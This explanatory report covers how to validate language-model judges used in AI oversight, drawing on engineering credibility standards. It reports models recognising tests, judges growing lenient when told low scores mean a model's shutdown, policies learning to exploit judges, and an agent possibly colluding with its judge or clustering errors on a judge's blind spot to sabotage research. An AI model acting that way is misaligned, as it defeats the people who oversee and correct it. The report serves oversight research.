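Many models can now recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where AUC is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an independent replication on 37 open models.

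Noticing a test unprompted and acting on it is different from recognising one when asked, and harder to measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a language model scored answers from 0 to 100 for signs that the model writing them knew it was being tested. For some models, it gave 57% to 67% of the answers a score above zero, while a judge with a coarser scale found signs in only 3% to 6%.

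This matters for a simulated judge as well as for a policy. The closest evidence comes from *Context Over Content*, in which Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models classify 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the task with one sentence added to the instructions about the consequences of the scores. Depending on the version, low scores would mean retraining or shutting down the model that wrote the responses, or high scores would mean releasing it to millions of users.

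The judges usually became more lenient. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of flagging subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges flagged fewer responses than before, or the same number. One of the judges wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgements found no mention of the consequences. Reading a judge's reasoning may therefore not reveal the problem.

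Gupta and colleagues told the judges about the stakes, so their experiment doesn't show that judges infer the stakes on their own. But if a judge did behave differently in tests, every method that relies on a sample of its verdicts would be unreliable, because agreement rates, bias corrections and confidence intervals all assume that the judge treats the sampled plans like the rest. Testing more plans wouldn't fix this, since it would only make the estimate of the judge's behavior in tests more precise.

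The laboratory can avoid much of this problem by choosing the sample afterwards. It would run the judge on all 20,000 plans as usual, record the verdicts, and then pick 400 plans at random for the experts. Nothing could mark those plans as a test when the judge read them, because nobody had chosen them yet. The judge's behaviour could still change later, or only in rare circumstances that the sample misses.

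Some tests have to come before any real use, and the laboratory should make these as realistic as it can. The instructions, format and surrounding software should be the same as in real use, and the plans should come from the model that will write the real ones. Li and colleagues found that, for records of real use, the model that produced a record accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like their models considered it. The style of old test plans could therefore reveal that they are part of a test.

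### Revalidating during training

Before training starts, the laboratory should decide how often its experts will check the policy, what result will make it stop training, and which expert verdicts it will use for each purpose.

Each check has to use new plans from the current policy, and the experts should judge them without seeing the simulated judge's verdicts. The most informative result is how the judge's and the experts' acceptance rates change during training. For example, the judge might accept 80% of plans at the start and the experts 70%. If the judge later accepts 95% and the experts still accept 70%, the policy has become better only at producing plans that the judge accepts.

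Small checks can miss a decline. When acceptance is near 70%, the difference in acceptance rate between two checks of 100 plans each has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for checks of 400 plans each. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of signalling a decline that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The laboratory could require two bad checks in a row before it stops, but it would then react later to a real decline.

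The laboratory can't copy the stopping point from an earlier run, because Ye and Benton found that the point of over-optimisation varied widely between runs and that the damage was hard to reverse. It should therefore save the policy at every check and, when the stopping rule is met, return to the last version from before the decline. Limiting the number of steps or the distance from the original policy gives some protection between checks. Shorter evaluations from the judge may be another warning sign, and noticing them requires no experts. Kenton and colleagues found that their judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the policy learned to exploit it.

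The laboratory needs separate expert verdicts for updating the simulated judge, deciding when to stop training, and estimating the final policy's quality. Ye and Benton reused the reviews from their checks to update the judge's instructions, which saves expert time but means those reviews can't serve as an independent test. Verdicts used only to choose a version of the policy also give a biased estimate of that version's quality. If ten saved versions all had a true acceptance rate of 70% and experts checked 100 plans from each, the highest observed rate would be about 77% by chance.

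Keeping some verdicts out of training also protects against a policy that learns to fool the experts. Once the experts' feedback shapes the reward, training favours plans they overrate, just as it favours plans the judge overrates. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers. The final check should therefore include experts whose verdicts never influenced training, and allow more time for each plan than the training reviews did. The laboratory can also run a few of the accepted experiments, since their results don't depend on how persuasive the plans were.

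## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a given use

The laboratory has found that its simulated judge agrees with the experts on 82% of plans, accepts 47% of the plans they would reject, and would probably become less accurate if the plan-writing model trained against it. The laboratory must still decide whether to use the judge, and engineers have a procedure for making such decisions. ASME's V&V 40 standard (2018), which covers computer models of medical devices, matches the amount of evidence to the harm that a wrong answer could do. The standard's committee concentrated on how much verification and validation a given use requires because other publications already explain how to do that work, according to its presentation, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*.

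### The steps of V&V 40

Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe the procedure:

1. State the question of interest, which is the decision somebody has to make. The laboratory's question might be which of the 20,000 plans to carry out.
2. State the context of use, which is what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence people will consider.
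3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of deciding wrongly.
4. Set credibility goals in proportion to the risk.
5. Gather the evidence through verification and validation.
6. Judge whether the evidence is adequate for the context of use.

Credibility here means trust in a model's predictions for one context of use.

*Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists 13 factors that engineers go through to set the goals, including software quality, the choice of test samples and the comparison of outputs. For each factor, the engineers choose how rigorous to be. ASME gives four levels for comparing outputs. At the lowest level, engineers compare the model's results with the experiment's by eye. At the second, they measure the differences. At the third, they also include the uncertainty in either the model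 or the experiment, and at the highest they include both. The laboratory would reach the highest level by reporting its agreement rate along with both the variation between the judge's runs and the inconsistency of the experts.

The last step includes checking applicability, which is how relevant the tests are to the real use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around a hip implant. Engineers may validate it with strain gauges on a synthetic bone in a laboratory, then use it for living patients whose anatomy and movements vary. Even if the model matches the laboratory measurements very well, there can still be a large gap between the test and the real use. A simulated judge has a similar gap if experts supplied the test verdicts in a quiet trial but normally judge plans under pressure and after talking to the people who wrote them.

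ASME suggests redefining the context of use if nobody can collect the evidence the goals require. A less ambitious use carries less risk, so it needs less evidence.

### How NASA and the FDA rate risk

NASA uses the same two ingredients in what it calls a criticality assessment, with five levels for each:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
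|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Projects in the red boxes are clear candidates for following NASA's full standard. For projects in the yellow boxes, managers and the agency's technical authority decide together whether to follow it, and for those in the green boxes there is no pressing reason to do so. Catastrophic consequences include death, permanent disability and the cancellation of a major project. The simulation's influence depends on what else the decision-makers know. It is controlling if the simulation is their only information, and negligible if they have ample data from the real system.

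Under one of NASA's rules, credible results from a second simulation can lower the first one's influence on a decision from "controlling" to "significant". This rule transfers badly to simulated judges because two language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model's approval may add little information.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted V&V 40 for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its first three steps are those of V&V 40. The company then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate.

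Two invented examples show how the rating works. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI model checks images of every vial for the right fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which keeps the AI's influence low and reduces the model risk to medium without any change to the AI.

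The FDA lists five options for a company whose evidence falls short: add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that limit the harm, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use.

The guidance was still a nonbinding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The FDA has a final guidance on the credibility of simulations, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), but it covers only models based on physics or known mechanisms, so it doesn't apply to language models.

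### Four uses of a simulated judge

Neither agency has rated simulated judges for AI oversight. The ratings below apply NASA's scales to the laboratory as an illustration, and another laboratory with different plans could reasonably choose other levels.

| Use | Influence | Consequence of error | Least proportionate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in for people in research on oversight methods | Moderate, if people test the most promising methods | Minor | A comparison with people in one related experiment, then a test on people before anyone relies on the result |
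| Choosing which plans the experts review | Significant | Minor if the laboratory shelves unread plans, significant if it carries them out | Expert verdicts on a random sample of the unread plans, repeated regularly |
| Supplying the reward in training | Controlling | Moderate to significant | Advantage correlation from about 1,000 expert scores, fresh expert checks with a stopping rule, and a final test by other experts |
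| Approving plans without a person | Controlling | Up to catastrophic | A strict upper limit on dangerous approvals, tests with planted flaws, independent review and continued random checks |

The research use is in a yellow box. If researchers skip the test on people, the simulation's influence becomes controlling, but the use stays in a yellow box as long as an error would have only minor consequences. If a developer then adopts the winning method to supervise a powerful model, an error could do much more harm, and the same experiment moves into a red box.

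When the judge selects which plans people read, the risk depends on what happens to the other plans. Suppose the laboratory shelves every plan the judge rejects and has its experts review the rest. It would lose nearly 800 plans that the experts would have accepted, which may be acceptable given the time saved. Now suppose it sends only the judge's rejections to the experts and carries out the other 15,700 plans unread. The judge is then in effect approving plans on its own, including about 2,700 that the experts would have rejected.

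A human reviewer also lowers the judge's influence only if the reviewer exercises their own judgement. Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong. The FDA recommends testing the person and the AI together if they will work together. The laboratory should therefore measure how often experts catch bad plans when they can see the judge's verdict.

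The 82% agreement is weak evidence that the judge is suitable for training, because over-optimisation changes the plans the judge has to assess correctly. Most of the evidence has to come from checks during the training run, so the laboratory can't finish its assessment before training starts.

The laboratory's present judge is unfit to give final approval to anything important, because it accepts nearly half of the plans the experts would reject. Improving it might take thousands of expert verdicts. Adding a separate check, as with the vials, could be cheaper. For example, a safety officer could read every plan that involves hazardous materials. The laboratory could also let the judge approve only inexpensive computer experiments that somebody can stop at any time.

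### What a strict claim costs

Suppose a laboratory has a much better judge and wants to show that it almost never approves a dangerous plan. Experts check n randomly chosen verdicts and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

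For 400 checks without a failure, the bound is about 0.75%. At that rate, there would be nearly 150 failures among the 19,600 plans that nobody else has read. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the experts would need about 30,000 checks without a failure. At ten minutes each, those checks would take 5,000 hours, or two to three years for one full-time expert.

Even a good judge would often fail such a test. A judge with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 checks. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 134,000. If the laboratory decided in advance to tolerate one failure, it would need about 47,000 checks to support the same bound.

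The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every failure. If they miss half of them, 400 apparently clean checks support a bound of only about 1.5%. When the plan-writing model changes, the laboratory can't simply reuse the old count.

Combining several safeguards can require far fewer tests if their failures are independent. Suppose the laboratory wants to let through at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous plans, and it has two judges that each miss at most 1%. Showing that each judge meets this limit takes about 300 tests on dangerous plans with no misses. If the judges' misses are independent, both miss the same plan at most 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. But if the second judge misses half of the plans that the first one misses, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 200. The laboratory therefore needs evidence that the misses are independent, which it can test directly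 only on the few plans that the first judge got wrong.

### When the evidence shares a weakness

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies the same problem in safety assessments as a whole. It examines a plan to have AI agents research how to make their successors safe and then combine the findings into one estimate of the remaining risk. That estimate can be badly wrong even if no single finding is.

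In the paper's example, an AI agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same false theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be worthless.

The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is safe. Ten independent papers shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which lowers the risk to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all ten results, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The risk is then about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, which is about a hundred times higher.

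*Automated alignment is harder than you think* names three sources of such correlations, and each has a counterpart in the laboratory's evidence:

- AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. The laboratory's judge may share them with the plan-writing model, and with any model that helps to check the judge.
- Human reviewers share biases. If the experts all overlook one kind of flaw, their verdicts will hide it in the agreement rate, the bias correction and the checks during training.
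- Research projects share assumptions and methods. If plans with planted flaws don't resemble plans with natural ones, every test that uses planted flaws will mislead in the same way.

Correlations can be hard to find, since a group of results may be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. They can also appear suddenly, for instance when several studies rest on the assumption that models can't do something and a new model learns to do it. Choosing a few key studies makes the evidence easier to combine, but somebody then has to trust the choice. One partial remedy from engineering is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions and with what probability, though it helps only with dependencies that somebody has thought of.

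The laboratory can reduce the problem by seeking types of evidence that would be misleading for different reasons. Running a few of the approved experiments is more useful than a third agreement test with the same experts, because an experiment can reveal a flaw that both the experts and the judge missed.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Developers train it through debate to give correct answers, run it in a data centre with no outside connection, and keep training it while it works. The developers would have to defend four claims:

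1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. More exactly, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

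The second claim involves the human judge. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal process in which a judge assesses every path through all possible arguments and counterarguments. This would take far too long, so debate is meant to reach the same answers by following a single path. The answers will be true only if the judge's decisions are accurate enough. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't.

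With a human judge, developers need to show that the person's systematic error relative to reality is limited. If a simulated judge replaces the person, as the sketch assumes, developers also need to show that the simulation's systematic error relative to the person is limited. To support the rest of the argument, this second claim must cover the questions that trained debaters put to the judge throughout training and use.

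The two errors can add up. If the experts are wrong about 10% of plans and the simulated judge disagrees with them on 18%, the judge is wrong about somewhere between 8% of plans, if it corrects all of the experts' mistakes, and 28%, if it repeats them all.

For the further claim, Buhl and colleagues mainly worry that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but leave open whether this will work for very capable judges. Such tests wouldn't be enough, because a judge with no hidden aims can still be too lenient, or respond to debate differently from people, as the prompted models in Carro and colleagues' experiment did. Developers would also need regular human verdicts on current debates.

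A low average error may not be enough either. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but UK AISI points out that an advanced model might control where they occur. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, makes one harmful error per run on average, and needs ten errors in a run to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. If one run in a hundred contains 100 errors and the others contain none, the average is the same, but the chance rises to 1%. A simulated judge with a consistent blind spot could cause errors to cluster like this, because an agent that finds the blind spot can exploit it repeatedly.

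UK AISI hopes to design debate protocols that keep debaters from consulting people on questions where people are systematically wrong, even if nobody knows in advance which questions those are. Such a protocol might also protect against a simulated judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues consider the whole argument weak with current techniques, and it applies only where a small number of errors can't cause great harm.

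### Whether validation is possible at all

Some philosophers and scientists object to the word "validation". Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system, such as groundwater flow. Natural systems are open, meaning their behaviour depends on conditions nobody fully knows. Different models can also fit the same observations, and errors within one model can cancel out. On this view, a successful prediction partly confirms a model but never establishes that the model is true or that its next prediction will be right.

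Both points apply to simulated judges. The experts' verdicts depend on their mood, their colleagues and what they have read recently. Many different judges would fit the same 400 verdicts, just as the direct translator and the human simulator fit the same training answers in the SmartVault example.

The usual reply is that validation, as engineers define it, is a matter of degree and depends on the use. NASA's definition refers to a simulation's intended uses and doesn't require the simulation to be true in general. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) draws on a similar view from philosophy called adequacy for purpose, which assesses a model in relation to a target, user, method, circumstances and purpose.

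Somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable for a given use. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a study of simulated blood flow, describes this decision as often subjective. It suggests comparing the simulation's error with how far its prediction is from the level at which blood cells are damaged. A large error is acceptable if the prediction is far from that level. The laboratory can apply the same reasoning to its estimate that the experts would accept between 66% and 74% of the plans. The estimate is precise enough if the laboratory will keep the plan-writing model as long as the experts would accept half of the plans, but not if it requires 72%.

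The reply is convincing when people can keep comparing predictions with outcomes. It is much weaker for plans that no expert can assess, because the laboratory can state the purpose exactly and still have no way to measure the error. The objection largely holds for those plans.

### Reporting and independent review

People outside the laboratory can judge its evidence only if they know how it was produced. Chehbouni and colleagues offer a template for reporting evaluations that use language models as judges, with 45 questions on five cards. The table gives one question from each card, with an answer the laboratory might write.

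| Card | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Who is the intended audience? | The managers who choose which plans to fund |
| Evaluation criteria | What do the criteria miss? | Plans that the experts accept but that later fail |
| Prototyping | When did you stop tuning? | After testing ten prompts on 200 of the 400 plans |
| Pipeline | Which model version did you use, and when? | The exact version, with dates and settings |
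| Evaluation | What harm could incorrect results do? | The laboratory could run a dangerous experiment |

Other questions are whether the tests included hard cases, whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all, and when the developers will update or retire the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues note that evaluators usually finish by correlating the model's scores with some reference, which covers only one aspect of validity.

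The cards cover all kinds of automated evaluation and set no pass mark. For a simulated judge, the laboratory should add whose verdicts the model simulates, how consistent those people are, which kinds of plan the tests covered, and in which direction the model errs. It should also report the maximum acceptable error it set before seeing the results.

NASA recommends that reports include dissenting technical opinions and end by stating whether the results are credible enough for the actual use. Engineers should also tell managers about serious concerns as soon as they know of them. In the Columbia case, the analysis that senior managers heard no longer included the warning about the foam's size.

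The laboratory also has an incentive to rate its own risks as low, because a low rating saves expert time. An outside reviewer should therefore agree to the ratings and the pass mark before testing starts. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the test plan with the agency at that stage. The reviewer could also draw the random sample of plans and receive the experts' verdicts directly, so the laboratory can't leave out inconvenient ones. A reviewer who relies on the same language model as the judge would add little independence.

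Approval should also expire when conditions change. The FDA recommends monitoring a model's performance throughout its use and deciding in advance what will trigger new tests. For the laboratory, the triggers would include a new version of the judge or the plan-writing model, a move into a new research field, and a rise in the judge's acceptance rate without a matching rise in the experts' rate.
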